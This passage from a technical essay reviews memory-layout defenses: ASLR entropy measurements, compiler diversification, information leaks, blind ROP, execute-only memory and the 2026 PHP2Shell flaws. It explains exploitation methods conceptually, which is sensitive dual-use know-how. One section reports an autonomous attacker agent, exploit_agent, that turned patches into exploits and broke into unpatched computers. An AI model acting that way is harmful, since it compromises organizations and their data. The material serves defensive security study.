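Milder responses can also fail. If the watcher acts after ten crashes in a minute, the attacker can cause only nine. If it blocks the network address that sent the bad request, the attacker can use a botnet of several hundred thousand hijacked computers, each of which needs to connect only once. And if a large site spreads requests over many servers, a watcher on one server detects only some of the crashes.

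The objection that an attacker can stay at nine crashes a minute is much weaker when the layout has more entropy. At that rate, finding a 16-bit offset takes two and a half days on average instead of 216 seconds, and finding a 28-bit offset takes 28 years instead of ten days. A limit too loose to protect the 2004 server would therefore be adequate for a program with 28 random bits.

A botnet defeats a watcher that blocks individual senders, but not one that limits how often the whole service may crash, because that limit applies wherever the requests come from. On a site with many servers, the watcher would have to add up crashes from all of them. Shacham and colleagues thought such a watcher would be difficult to build and didn't expect it to make better decisions than one on a single machine.

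The denial-of-service objection is harder to answer, because the defense does make such attacks more effective. A crash that would otherwise end one connection ends all of them if the server shuts down. Replacing crashed processes more slowly is a compromise that limits guessing without closing the service altogether. A bank may still prefer an outage to a break-in, though an online shop may not.

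Crash limits also do little about an attacker who spreads guesses over many machines. One guess at each of a million machines causes at most one crash on each, which no local limit would catch. With 16 bits of randomness, the attacker compromises about fifteen of them, and only somebody who compares crash reports from many machines could see the pattern.

### How much randomness current systems have

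The number of address bits in a processor gives only an upper limit on entropy. To measure what operating systems actually provide, Binosi and colleagues ran a test program millions of times on Linux, Windows 11 and macOS and recorded where about 60 objects landed in memory. They take 300 guesses a second as a realistic speed. Against a service that, like Apache, keeps one layout and replaces every crashed process, that speed gives these average times:

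| System and target | Measured entropy | Average time to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Linux 6.4, library smaller than 2 MB | 28.9 bits | 9 days |
| Linux 6.4, library larger than 2 MB | 19.0 bits | 15 minutes |
| Windows 11, libraries | 19.0 bits | 14 minutes |
| Windows 11, executable | 17.0 bits | 4 minutes |
| macOS 13.4 on an M1 processor, libraries | 15.6 bits | 84 seconds |
| macOS 13.4 on an M1 processor, executable | 11.6 bits | 5 seconds |

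Twenty years after the Apache attack, the code that attackers most want to reuse often has about as little entropy as it had then, despite the move to 64-bit processors. The low figures for macOS are partly due to Apple's larger, 16-kilobyte pages, but the possible positions for many objects there are also one to four megabytes apart. Some positions are also more likely than others, so an attacker who tries those first should need less time than one would estimate from the entropy.

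These times apply only if the program restarts after each crash. Many desktop programs don't, and a user whose browser crashes several times in a row will probably stop reopening it. Binosi and colleagues tested an actual attack only on Linux.

That test used an old version of `sudo`, which lets authorized users run commands as root. The version has a flaw that became public in 2021. An attacker with an ordinary account can restart `sudo` as often as necessary, and each restart produces a new layout, so with 19 bits of randomness the expected number of tries is 2^19, or about 524,000. Over 500 runs, the exploit took an average of 555,765 tries and just under 33 minutes. With eight copies running in parallel, the first success came after about four minutes.

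### How Linux lost nine bits

On Linux 5.17, libc's address had 28.8 bits of entropy. On version 6.4 it had 19.0, which makes a correct guess about 900 times as likely (the paper says almost 400). The cause was a performance change in version 5.18. Processors can handle memory faster in 2-megabyte pages than in 4-kilobyte ones, so Linux now loads large library files from the most common file systems at addresses that are multiples of 2 megabytes. This fixes the last 21 bits of the starting address instead of the last 12, which removes nine random bits. The blogger zolutal reported the drop in *ASLRn't* in early 2024 and found that 32-bit libraries of at least 2 megabytes had lost their randomization entirely.

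Libc may not run faster in return. Weimer (2024) pointed out in *ASLRn't is still alive and well on x86 kernels* that every part of libc the system loads is smaller than 2 megabytes, so it cannot use the large pages.

In *Toolchain Necromancy*, Krause (2024) identified a second cause of the same loss. For years, a standard tool for building Linux programs had marked its output as needing 2-megabyte alignment. The mark had no effect until Linux began applying it to programs in version 5.10 and libc later began applying it to libraries. Updating Linux or libc could therefore make old, unchanged files easier to attack. Krause found such files in the Linux packages for the workplace chat program Slack and for VMware's virtual machine software. Recompiling them with current tools fixes the problem.

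grsecurity's *paxtest release* gives separate measurements from 2024 that agree with those of Binosi and colleagues. On Debian, a widely used version of Linux, ordinary libraries had 28 bits and large ones 19. In 32-bit programs on the same machine, the executable had 8 bits and the libraries none. The company's own kernel did better, with 33 bits for ordinary libraries and 24 for large ones. It sells that kernel, but it also publishes the test program, so others can check the figures. grsecurity itself warns against relying on extra bits alone, because an attacker with a local account can still guess quickly, and says its product also limits repeated attempts.

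Linux distributions can also raise the number of random bits through a setting. Ubuntu increased it from 28 to 32 in an update to its 6.5 kernel, according to a user's report on its bug tracker, Launchpad. The user's copy of ThreadSanitizer, a tool for finding programming errors, had stopped working with the new value. Arch Linux later lowered the number in its kernel package 6.14.7.arch2-1, from 32 back to the standard 28, and from 16 to 8 for 32-bit programs.

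Figures published since then fall mostly in the same range. *Cybersecurity through Entropy Injection* (2025) lists 28 bits of entropy for libraries on Linux, 19 on Windows 10 and 16 on macOS, though its single figure for Linux doesn't reflect the lower entropy of large libraries. *LIPPEN* (2026), which proposes a hardware defense for pointers, puts conventional ASLR at 19 to 28 bits.

Some systems had no address-space randomization until recently. OSv is a unikernel, a stripped-down operating system that runs a single application, usually in the cloud. Its instances had nearly identical memory layouts until Wollman and Hastings (2026), in *Hardening the OSv Unikernel with Efficient Address Randomization*, randomized the positions of the application and its stacks.

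Testing whether an exploit fails is a poor substitute for measuring entropy. In *HAVE* (2026), a stack-overflow exploit succeeded every time on an unprotected program and failed in all 100 attempts on a fully randomized one. But 100 independent guesses would also all fail about two times in three against a layout with only eight random bits, so the result can't distinguish strong randomization from weak. A different exploit in the same tests succeeded in 33 percent of attempts against full randomization because it could read an address from the program's memory instead of guessing.

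## Compilers that give every user a different program

ASLR moves a whole library but doesn't change the code inside it. A compiler can vary that code too, because most lines of source code have several correct translations into machine instructions. A diversifying compiler picks among them at random, instead of always picking the same one as an ordinary compiler does, so each build has different bytes but behaves the same.

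The inside of a library matters more now that attackers don't need whole functions. Return-oriented programming, which Shacham described in 2007, is a code-reuse attack that strings together gadgets, short fragments of the target's own code that each end in a return instruction. The attacker overwrites the stack with a list of gadget addresses, and each gadget's return instruction makes the processor jump to the next address on the list. Homescu and colleagues explain that any sufficiently large program contains enough gadgets for any computation, but attackers usually need only a few to switch off the protection against running injected code. They then inject code as before.

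### How one extra byte removes a gadget

Instructions on PC processors vary in length, and the processor starts decoding at whatever byte it jumps to. A jump into the middle of an instruction can therefore run code that no programmer wrote. Homescu and colleagues give the example of the hexadecimal bytes `89 11 01 C3`, where `C3` on its own is the code for a return.

| | Bytes | Starting at the first byte | Starting at the second byte |
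|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary build | `89 11 01 C3` | Store a number, then add two others | Add to a number in memory, then return |
| With `90` inserted | `89 11 90 01 C3` | Store, do nothing, then add | One long instruction, with no return |

The byte `90` is a NOP, an instruction that does nothing, so the program still computes the same result. But if an attacker makes the processor start at the second byte, the processor now reads `C3` as part of a memory address, which removes the gadget.

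The NOP also moves all the code after it one byte further along. Homescu and colleagues built a compiler that chooses from five do-nothing instructions, one of them one byte long and the others two bytes. It inserts one before each ordinary instruction with a set probability. At 50 percent, the thousandth instruction moves by about 900 bytes on average, with a standard deviation of about 30 bytes. Its position therefore has roughly seven bits of entropy, and the position of the millionth instruction has about twelve.

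The shifts from NOP insertion add up along the program, so neighboring gadgets move almost together. Homescu and colleagues therefore overstate the protection when they argue that each gadget moves independently and the attacker must find each one separately. Once the attacker has found one gadget, locating a second one 100 instructions later requires guessing only about five bits. NOP insertion alone would therefore be weaker against guessing than even the 16-bit ASLR of 2004, though a defender can use both.

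### Registers, blocks and data structures

An optimizing compiler checks whether a change to the code is allowed and whether it would make the program faster. Larsen and colleagues describe a diversifying compiler as one that keeps the first check but replaces the second with a random choice. A random number generator makes these choices starting from a number called the seed, so the same source code, compiler and seed always produce the same program.

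Registers are small storage slots in the processor, and it rarely matters which one holds a value. In the example, the addition puts its result in `ebx`. If the compiler uses `esi` instead, the last two bytes become `01 C6`, and the hidden return disappears. The compiler could also keep `ebx` and either use the addition's other encoding, `03 D8`, or replace the addition with a subtraction, computing *a* + *b* as *a* − (−*b*).

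The compiler can also move larger pieces of code. It can put a function's basic blocks, which are stretches of instructions that always run from beginning to end, in any order if it adds jumps to connect them, and it can arrange whole functions freely. Moving functions also disrupts return-to-libc attacks, which changes inside a function would not do by themselves.

Compilers can also shuffle the fields in data structures. A program might keep a user's name, account number and access rights side by side in one record. An attacker who can write to a fixed distance from the start of the record could change the access rights. If the compiler shuffles the fields, the same write hits something else. All the code that uses the record must use the new order, and the compiler must not reorder any record whose layout other programs rely on, such as a file header.

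Compilers can only make changes they can prove harmless, which generally rules out replacing one algorithm with another. Language models can write a different algorithm for the same job, so they could produce variants that differ much more. But somebody would have to show that the new version behaves like the old one, because a mistake could give some users a vulnerability that the original program didn't have.

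### Scrambling the instructions themselves

Instruction-set randomization changes how the whole program is encoded. In its simplest form, it combines every byte with a secret key using exclusive-or, and the system reverses this by applying the key again just before each instruction runs. With the key `5A`, for example, the return instruction `C3` is stored in memory as `99`. If an attacker who doesn't know the key injects a plain `C3`, the system turns it into `99`, an unrelated instruction. Injected code becomes gibberish and usually crashes the program.

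Code-reuse attacks defeat this defense because the attacker supplies only addresses. The gadgets at those addresses are part of the program, so they are already encoded correctly and decode as usual. Non-executable memory also stops injected code, with almost no overhead.

Instruction-set randomization slowed programs because ordinary processors couldn't do the decoding, so software had to. In the figures Larsen and colleagues collected, one early system slowed the Apache web server by 62 percent, and another made `sendmail` take about 21 times as long. A later design reduced the average slowdown to 17 percent. Its designers also tried to stop attacks that reuse whole functions by making every function check for a secret number when called, but this slowed programs by 54 percent.

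### Who does the work, and who can see the result

A defender can vary a program when the vendor compiles it, when the user runs it, or at points in between. The choice determines who bears the overhead and what an attacker can learn.

| When the program changes | Who does the work | Does everyone download the same file? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compilation | Vendor | No | Building, storing and updating every variant |
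| Installation | User's computer, once | Yes | Rewriting machine code without its source |
| Loading | User's computer, at each start | Yes | Programs can no longer share one copy of a library in memory |
| Running | User's computer, continuously | Yes | Slower execution |

Simple ASLR avoids the difficulty with loading. Randomizing a program while it runs is mainly useful for things that don't exist earlier, such as heap objects and the machine code a browser generates from JavaScript. Randomizing that code slowed one JavaScript engine by 5 percent when researchers built the method into the engine, and by 250 percent when they added it from outside.

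A layout chosen at load time lasts only until the program restarts, and an attacker can't learn it from the file on disk. A vendor-compiled variant keeps the same internal layout until the next update, and anyone who can read the victim's file can find every gadget in it. But only the vendor's method gives different files to different people, which matters when the attacker is studying a patch.

Rewriting finished programs is also less reliable than compiling them differently, because instructions and data are mixed in the file and no method can always tell them apart. One tool avoids the problem by replacing instructions only with others of the same length, and only where it can identify code with certainty. It eliminates up to 80 percent of gadgets, compared with up to 99.99 percent for the compiler of Homescu and colleagues. Another tool eliminates more than 99.96 percent but must run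 the program in a virtual machine that corrects mistakes during execution, which slows the program by 13 to 16 percent.

### A unique build for each download

In *E unibus pluram* (2010), Franz, a compiler researcher at the University of California, Irvine, proposed moving diversification into the app store. Developers would submit programs and users would download them as usual, but the store would compile a new variant for each user. Franz argued that this had only just become practical because software no longer came on mass-produced CDs, compilers had become very reliable, and anyone could rent computing power by the hour. He added that most users had faster computers than they needed and might accept a small slowdown.

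Franz tested the cost on Firefox, which took half an hour to compile on one server, or about 9 cents per copy at early 2010 prices. Three years later, Homescu and colleagues reduced the cost to 0.7 cents per copy, or $7,020 for a million copies, using cheap spare capacity on Amazon's servers. They also cut compilation time by 60 percent by parsing and optimizing the source code once and repeating only the later steps for each variant. Storing a million copies took 38 terabytes and cost $103 a day.

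The cost is modest, but building the variants quickly enough is difficult. People downloaded Firefox 4 more than seven million times in its first 24 hours. At 0.39 hours per build, making that many variants within a day would take about 114,000 rented machines. A vendor could build a stock of variants in advance, but that would delay the release, which is dangerous when the release fixes a security flaw.

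### How many gadgets stay in place

Some differences between builds don't disturb an attack. If the compiler inserts NOPs directly in front of a gadget, an attacker who jumps to the old address will run through the NOPs and still reach the gadget. Homescu and colleagues therefore ignore inserted NOPs when they count surviving gadgets, meaning those that do the same thing at the same position in two builds. They measure positions from the start of the program's code, so the count doesn't include any protection from ASLR.

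Homescu, Neisius and colleagues (2013), in *Profile-guided Automated Software Diversity*, looked for a way to insert NOPs without slowing programs much. Most programs spend nearly all their time in a small part of their code. The compiler can run a program on sample input, count how often each part executes, and put fewer NOPs in the busy parts. For code that runs *x* times, the probability of inserting a NOP is

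*p*(*x*) = *p*max − (*p*max − *p*min) × log(1 + *x*) / log(1 + *x*max)

where *x*max is the count for the busiest code. Suppose the probability ranges from 0 to 30 percent and the busiest code runs a million times. Code that never runs gets the full 30 percent, code that runs a thousand times gets 15 percent, and the busiest code gets no NOPs at all.

On a standard set of benchmark programs, inserting NOPs everywhere with a probability of 50 percent caused an average slowdown of 8 percent, and up to 25 percent in the worst case. A uniform 30 percent cost 5 percent on average. With profiling and a range of 0 to 30 percent, the average slowdown was only 1 percent. (The 2015 article by Homescu and colleagues reports 5 percent for the uniform 50 percent setting, but on C programs only.)

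Profiling usually left few additional gadgets in place. The 2013 study gives counts for ten programs, and the table shows four of them, with each count averaged over 25 variants of the program.

| Program | Gadgets in the ordinary build | Survivors, 50% everywhere | Survivors, 0–30% with profiling | Gadgets shared by at least 12 of the 25 profiled variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lbm | 344 | 62 | 63 | 50 |
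| astar | 1,362 | 17 | 59 | 48 |
| perlbench | 43,065 | 25 | 26 | 40 |
| xalancbmk | 566,342 | 247 | 274 | 44 |

The percentages range from 18 percent of gadgets in lbm to 0.05 percent in xalancbmk, but they are a poor measure of safety. An attacker needs only a few suitable gadgets, however many others have disappeared. The last column is more informative, because an exploit that uses only the gadgets counted there might work against a large share of users.

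That column hardly changes with the size of the program, which suggests that the shared gadgets come from something all the programs have in common. The 2015 article identified a likely source in the small files of startup and shutdown code that every C program includes, which the diversifying compiler hadn't processed. A vendor could fix this by putting those files through the compiler too.

An attacker could also use gadgets that only some variants share. In xalancbmk, 109,543 gadgets appeared in at least two of the 25 profiled variants, but 25 variants form 300 pairs, so an average pair shares only a few hundred. To test whether shared gadgets were enough for an attack, Homescu and colleagues built 25 variants of PHP, the program that runs many websites, and used two automatic tools that find gadgets and assemble them into exploits. No attack built for one variant worked on another, and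 the tools couldn't build one from the shared gadgets. The result is encouraging, but the tools date from 2013, and a skilled attacker may still be able to build an exploit that they couldn't.

Inserting more NOPs does not always improve protection. In the 2015 tests on xalancbmk, the fewest gadgets survived when the probability of inserting a NOP before an instruction was about 26 percent, and protection weakened above 40 percent. At 100 percent, every instruction has a NOP in front of it, so the only choice left is which NOP to use.

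All these tests assume that the attacker has the source code and the compiler but knows neither the victim's seed nor the contents of the victim's copy.

### Crash reports, signatures and tests

When a program crashes, it often sends the developer a report with the address where it stopped. The developer's server uses the address to find the faulty line of source code and count how many users have the same problem. With diversified programs, the same fault produces a different address on each machine. Larsen and colleagues say that keeping a separate map of addresses for every variant would take too much space, and suggest translating each report into what an ordinary copy would have sent. Franz's design allows this because the developer can rebuild the user's exact variant from the seed.

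The seed is then a secret key like the one Pucella and Schneider describe, and a vendor that stores millions of seeds, or receives them in crash reports, becomes a new target for attackers. In 2014, Larsen and colleagues wrote that researchers had paid little attention to crash reports or patches.

Code signing conflicts with methods that rewrite the program during installation. The vendor attaches a digital signature to the file, and the operating system will not run the program if the file has changed. Load-time methods avoid this because they change only the copy in memory. An app store that compiles its own variants can sign each of them.

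But users could no longer compare a download's checksum, a short fingerprint of the file, with a published value. Franz replies that few people do so and that app stores already require users to trust the whole delivery chain. This is true, but Franz does not address another advantage of uniform copies. If a store or an intruder slipped a back door into one customer's copy, comparing it with other copies would reveal the change, unless every copy was already different.

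Distribution networks cache popular files by keeping a copy on servers near the users who want it. Caching doesn't help when every user gets a different file, and any leftover variants become useless when the next version comes out. Vendors would have to pay for this inefficiency, whereas methods that run on the user's machine spread the burden across all users.

Testing is harder to settle. Companies normally test the exact program they ship, which is impossible if every customer gets a different one. Franz proposes testing one representative variant and relying on the compiler for the rest. Apple had already moved millions of users to a different type of processor by translating their programs automatically, without testing each result. The argument works for errors in the compiler but is weaker for the hidden bugs that Forrest and colleagues warned about, which may appear only in untested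 variants.

### What people actually run

By 2014, ASLR, stack canaries and non-executable memory were the only defenses of this general kind in wide use, and all of them slowed programs very little. Larsen and colleagues cite an estimate that a new defense must keep its slowdown below 5 to 10 percent to be widely adopted. Profiled NOP insertion easily meets that standard, so speed does not explain why ordinary software does not use it. A more likely reason is that it would require changes in distribution, support and testing. The Irvine group distributed diversified copies of Firefox, but no major app store has adopted Franz's proposal.

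The methods that have spread avoid most of those changes. Since 2017, the operating system OpenBSD has relinked its kernel on each user's machine. Linking is the last step of a build, in which a tool joins separately compiled files into one program. OpenBSD ships the same compiled files to everyone, so it doesn't have to build variants, and each computer joins the files in a new random order for each start. The system does the same with its C library. But the contents of each compiled file stay in the same order, so the method doesn't remove the gadgets inside them.

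In the same year, Linux gained an option to shuffle the fields of selected kernel data structures during compilation. The option is most useful to organizations that build their own kernels and keep the random seed for the shuffle private. A Linux distribution that compiles one kernel for all its users gives them all the same layout. It also has to make the seed available, to attackers as well as users, because anyone who compiles an additional driver needs to know where the fields are.

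### Hiding a flaw from people who read the patch

Attackers can locate a security flaw by comparing a program before and after the patch, then write an exploit to use against people who haven't installed the update. If a vendor diversifies each release, the comparison also turns up thousands of meaningless differences. Larsen and colleagues describe a method that repeats the diversification until comparison tools can no longer match the two versions. It made programs 5 to 30 percent slower and their code 15 to 20 percent larger.

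Franz wanted to ensure that an attacker never gets both a flawed program and its matching fix. The store can send every user a complete new variant with each update, or it can save bandwidth by sending only a patch. For a patch, the user's computer sends its seed and version number to the store, which rebuilds the old program, builds the new one with the same seed, and sends back the difference. Franz says that such a patch is meaningless to anyone without the copy it was made for.

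But an attacker can also download a copy and then request its update. Both builds use the same seed, so the real change stands out clearly. Only replacing the whole program with a build from a new seed prevents this. Even then, an attacker can remove some of the artificial differences. Homescu and colleagues did so when they counted surviving gadgets, deleting the NOPs and sorting the remaining instructions before comparing two builds.

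Attackers now use AI to find flaws by reading patches. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, describes attackers who have gone from prompting chatbots to running groups of autonomous agents. Google's researchers found one such system, exploit_agent, on an attacker's unprotected server. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that the system examined software updates, worked out which flaw each one fixed, and attacked computers that were still unpatched, with nobody directing the individual steps. The server also held stolen data. Google did not disclose how many organizations the system had broken into, and it said that some AI-written exploits failed.

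This makes hiding patches more valuable, but a diversifying compiler would have done little against exploit_agent. *Google Says AI Agents Now Turn Patches Into Working Exploits* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the system compared versions of popular web applications, and that one published excerpt shows it examining a plugin for the website software WordPress. WordPress plugins come as readable source code, so an attacker can compare two versions without reading machine code. Developers of open-source programs such as Linux and Firefox also publish their fixes as source code. Release notes and security advisories give further hints, and diversification doesn't change them.

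Complete replacement could even make users less safe if it slows updates. Faisal writes that, according to Google's researchers, defenders have about 24 hours to patch an internet-facing system. In August 2026, researchers using language models built working exploits for two flaws in PaperCut, a program that manages office printers, within a day of their disclosure. Four days later, attackers hit hundreds of organizations. One flaw let them skip the login, and the other made the server load code it should have rejected. Neither exploit depends on where gadgets lie in memory, so both would have worked on every variant.

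## Leaks that reveal the randomized layout

The guessing times for ASLR assume that a wrong guess only rules out one value. That assumption fails if there is an information leak, meaning a flaw or side effect that reveals the randomized details. An attacker who can find out the layout doesn't have to guess it, however many random bits it contains.

The leak can be small. A running program stores pointers (memory addresses) throughout its memory, including the return addresses on the stack. If it sends back a few more bytes than it should, or prints an address in an error message, it may reveal a pointer without crashing.

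Under ordinary ASLR, one leaked pointer into a library is enough to locate the whole library, because the system moves the library as a block. Suppose that in the attacker's own copy of libc, the function `puts` lies 200,000 bytes after `system`. If the victim's program leaks the address of `puts`, the attacker subtracts 200,000 to get the address of `system`. This calculation is equally easy whether ASLR randomizes sixteen bits of the address or forty.

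A leaked pointer into one library often reveals where the others are. *Poking Holes in Information Hiding*, by Oikonomopoulos, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, describes how Linux 3.14 placed a program's libraries in one area of memory, normally with gaps of a known size between them. The stack and the heap have their own random offsets, but they contain pointers to each other and to the code, so an attacker who can read memory repeatedly can follow these pointers from one area to the next. Because leaks are so common, Oikonomopoulos and colleagues no longer consider ASLR by itself a strong defense against advanced attacks.

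### Mapping a shuffled program during the attack

A diversifying compiler seems to solve this problem by giving every function its own random position. The distance from `puts` to `system` then differs in every variant, so the attacker can't look it up, and one leaked pointer reveals only the code right around it.

*Just-In-Time Code Reuse* (Snow, Monrose and colleagues, 2013) showed that a stronger leak defeats this defense too. The attacker has one valid pointer into the program's code and a flaw that allows reading memory at any chosen address, as often as needed. Browser attacks often meet these conditions, because JavaScript in a web page can use the flaw to read memory and do the necessary calculations on the victim's computer.

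The attack first reads the memory page that the pointer leads to. Code that calls a function elsewhere must contain that function's location in some form, so the first page gives the addresses of other pages, and those pages give more. The attack follows only these references because reading an unused address would crash the program. It then searches the collected code for gadgets and assembles an exploit for that variant while the victim is still looking at the web page. Snow and colleagues demonstrated this on Internet Explorer 8 on Windows 7.

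Homescu and colleagues' counts of surviving gadgets measure protection only against an exploit prepared in advance. An exploit that builds itself during the attack can work even if the variants have no gadgets in common, as long as each variant contains a usable set. A program the size of a browser almost certainly does.

Shuffling the code still makes an attack harder, because a single leaked pointer is no longer enough. The attacker must be able to read memory repeatedly and adjust the exploit to what they find.

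### Learning a secret one byte at a time

Attackers can also learn a layout from a program that never sends them any of its memory. In *Hacking Blind*, Bittau, Belay and colleagues (2014) did this by observing only whether the program crashed. Their method needs a stack overflow and a server that replaces each crashed process with a copy that has the same layout, as Apache did in the 2004 attack.

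Suppose an eight-byte secret, such as a stack canary, lies just beyond the buffer. An attacker who overwrites all eight bytes at once must guess among 256^8 combinations. But an input that is one byte too long overwrites only the first byte of the secret. If the new byte matches the old one, the server answers as usual. If it differs, the process crashes. After at most 256 tries, the attacker knows the first byte and can go on to the second.

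| Method | Most tries needed | Average number of tries |
|---|---|---|
| All eight bytes at once | 256^8, or about 18 quintillion | About 9 quintillion |
| One byte at a time | 8 × 256 = 2,048 | 1,028 |

Guessing the bytes together multiplies the possibilities, while guessing them separately only adds them up. (Linux normally sets one byte of the canary to zero, which leaves seven to find.)

The same arithmetic applies to addresses. The 28 random bits in the address of a Linux library are spread over four bytes, with four bits in one byte and eight in each of the others. Guessing them all together takes about 134 million tries on average, while guessing one byte at a time takes 8.5 + 3 × 128.5, or 394. At 300 guesses a second, this cuts the time from five days to just over one second. The actual figures differ slightly because a wrong address sometimes leads to code that doesn't crash.

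Bittau and colleagues also attacked programs of which they had no copy. Once their tool had learned the canary and an address, it tried other addresses and identified useful gadgets by how the server reacted. It then used those gadgets to make the server send its own program code over the network. The tool obtained a command shell in fewer than 4,000 requests, or about 20 minutes, on each of three targets: the web server nginx, the database MySQL with a flawed encryption library, and a toy server that stood in for proprietary software. This weakens the case for giving every customer a unique build, because that defense relies on the attacker not having the victim's copy.

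Jonathan Ganz and Sean Peisert later used the byte-by-byte method to measure address randomization. In *ASLR*, they found the address of a function more than 700 times on each of six versions of Linux and BSD and noted which bits changed. The method worked even on the system with the most entropy, where 28 bits varied. However, they ran it against a flawed server that they had written themselves and compiled without canaries.

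Watching for crashes works better here than it did against the Apache attack. Even 394 tries cause hundreds of crashes, so a limit of ten crashes would almost always stop the attack. Randomizing the layout again after every crash would also help, since the bytes the attacker had already learned would no longer be correct.

### Timing the processor

Some leaks come from the hardware and need no flaw in the program. A processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache, so its speed depends on what it has used before. It also caches parts of the tables it uses to find memory, and each entry's place in the cache depends on the address the processor looked up. An attacker's code can time its own memory accesses to work out address bits that it has no permission to read. Gras, Razavi and colleagues did this with JavaScript in a browser in *ASLR on the Line* (2017).

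Fixing the browser's bugs doesn't close such a channel, but browser makers can make the timing harder to measure by giving web pages a less precise clock. The attacker also has to run code on the victim's machine, which a web page can do but someone sending requests to a server usually can't.

### Code that runs but cannot be read

The attack by Snow and colleagues depends on reading code, and a processor normally lets a program read any page it can run. *Readactor* (Crane, Liebchen and colleagues, 2015) removes that permission. It combines a diversifying compiler with execute-only memory, which holds code that the program can run but cannot read as data.

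Ordinary memory permissions on PCs had no such setting, so Crane and colleagues used a second layer of permissions that processor makers had added for virtual machines. The compiler also had to move any data it would normally store among the instructions, because the program still needs to read that data.

Blocking reads of the code isn't enough, because return addresses and function pointers are stored in readable memory. An attacker who collects them can locate parts of the code without reading it. Readactor therefore replaces each of these pointers with the address of a trampoline, a short piece of code that only jumps to the real destination. The trampolines are also stored in execute-only memory, in random order, so a leaked pointer doesn't show where the function is.

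| What the attacker can read | Ordinary ASLR | Shuffled code | Shuffled, execute-only code with trampolines |
|---|---|---|---|
| One code pointer | The position of the whole library | The position of one piece of code | The position of one trampoline |
| Any readable memory, repeatedly | The position of every library | Most of the code, page by page | Data and trampoline addresses, but no code |

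Readactor slowed a standard set of benchmark programs by 6.4 percent on average, which is within the limit for wide adoption that Larsen and colleagues cite. Crane and colleagues also used it to protect the whole Chromium browser, including the code Chromium generates from JavaScript.

Execute-only memory is of little use unless the code is also shuffled, because an attacker who can't read the victim's libc can read an identical copy of their own. OpenBSD already relinked its C library in a random order, and since 2023 it has also made program code execute-only on several types of processor.

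The trampolines have their own weakness, because an attacker who knows which trampoline leads to a function can call that function without knowing its address. The attacker can identify the right trampoline from the data around a pointer. For example, if a program always keeps the pointer to a certain function in the third slot of a certain table, anyone who finds the table can copy the pointer from that slot. Rudd, Skowyra and colleagues (2017), who included several of Readactor's developers, built such attacks in *Address Oblivious Code Reuse*. These attacks have to use whole functions, which gives the attacker less freedom than arbitrary gadgets do.

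### Finding hidden memory by the gaps around it

Other defenses put their most sensitive data, such as a protected second copy of all return addresses, in a small region at a random address and make sure no pointer leads to it. Then even an attacker who can read any address doesn't know which one to read. Most of the address space is empty, and reading an empty address crashes the program. Many researchers considered this approach safe on 64-bit systems.

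Oikonomopoulos and colleagues found the hidden regions by measuring the empty space around them. A program can reserve a block of memory only if some gap between the occupied areas is large enough. If an attacker can influence the size of the block a server requests, and can tell from the reply whether the request succeeded, each request reveals whether the largest gap is at least that size. Linux makes this easy because it can reserve huge ranges of addresses without providing physical memory until the program uses them.

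The largest gap in a typical 64-bit Linux program covers about 130,000 gibibytes, and a hidden region inside it splits it in two. The attacker first looks for the size of the larger part, which must be between about 65,000 and 131,000 gibibytes. Each answer halves that range, so about 34 answers determine the size to the exact page, whereas blind probing could take billions of attempts. The larger part may lie below or above the hidden region. If it lies below, its size gives the region's address directly. If it lies above, the attacker also needs the address where the gap ends, which they can find by following ordinary pointers. An attacker who can make the server keep some of the blocks it reserves can also find out which side the larger part is on, without risking a crash.

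This attacker must be able to read and write anywhere in memory before the search begins, and the server must survive failed requests for memory. But hidden regions are supposed to stop attackers this strong, and Oikonomopoulos and colleagues found suitable memory requests in several widely used server programs. Execute-only memory doesn't have this particular problem because the processor enforces the restriction, so an attacker who finds an execute-only page still can't read it.

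### The PHP flaws of October 2026

On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP released emergency patches for two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that let a stranger run commands on a web server by sending it specially crafted requests. Both flaws occur when PHP reaches its memory limit partway through a request and leaves its internal records in a faulty state.

The security company Calif worked with OpenAI and Wiz to find the flaws. Calif's *A tale of two PHP remote vulnerabilities* dates the first discovery to early August, a few days into an audit of PHP. A user had reported a related memory problem in 2020, and professional auditors found it again in 2024. It remained unfixed because nobody had proved an attacker could exploit it.

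Triggering the flaws was much easier than exploiting them. AndrewMohawk (2026), in *Picking apart PHP2Shell*, triggered both, but to run a command he still needed memory addresses from the running PHP process. Those addresses depended on the exact PHP build, processor type and server setup, as well as on ASLR.

Antipov (2026), in *ASLR больше не спасает. Для PHP2Shell нашли универсальный эксплоит*, reports that the security company VulnCheck then developed an exploit that makes the server's PHP process reveal the addresses and uses them to run code. VulnCheck first showed this on PHP 8.4.26. By the evening of 22 October, one day after the patches, the same exploit worked unchanged on all seventeen releases from 8.4.10 to 8.4.26.

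VulnCheck gave its exploit only to selected customers. On servers with ARM processors, it could leak addresses but not yet run code. VulnCheck also found that a public exploit that got past ASLR worked only on PHP 8.4.26 with the standard memory configuration. The company warned that attackers could use AI to recreate its own technique, according to OpenNET's *Для уязвимостей PHP2Shell анонсирован первый эксплоит, обходящий рандомизацию адресов* (2026).

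VulnCheck scanned the internet and found 2,608,039 machines that appeared to run PHP. It judged all but 54 vulnerable or probably vulnerable. Antipov explains that this is an upper estimate, because 1.13 million of the machines didn't reveal their version and Linux distributions sometimes repair an old version without changing its number. About 42 percent of the machines ran branches of PHP that no longer receive regular releases. Those branches are all older than 8.4, and VulnCheck had not tested its exploit on them.

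### A guess and a routine first step

An attacker who guesses the layout has to start again on every machine, so compromising ten thousand servers with 28 random bits each would take more than a trillion guesses.

The addresses that VulnCheck's exploit reads from one server are also useless on the next, but the exploit can read new ones the same way at the start of every attack. If reading and using the addresses takes four requests per server, attacking ten thousand servers takes 40,000. The work of handling the random layout has moved from *a*, the effort per target, to *F*, the one-time effort. This makes the exploit as reusable as the lpr script, even though no two targets have the same layout.

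A leak can also be quieter than guessing, because reading an address may cause no crash at all.

An exploit that works on seventeen releases also has to handle differences that ASLR doesn't cause. Compiling a new release usually changes the distances between functions, including the distance used to find `system` from `puts`. VulnCheck's exploit presumably works out these differences from the leaked memory or avoids depending on them. Either way, version differences within one branch of PHP no longer protect against this exploit.

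### Why mass attacks were slow to come

Two days after the patches, the widely predicted wave of break-ins had not arrived. Luitjes (2026), in *I want my Wednesday back*, attributed this to the variety among real servers. The best public exploit he could find has to match the exact build and send four requests in a row to the same worker, one of the many PHP processes a server runs in parallel. It works in a test setup with the default 150 workers and no other visitors. On a busy website, the attacker knows neither the build nor the number of workers, and other visitors' requests keep arriving between the attacker's own.

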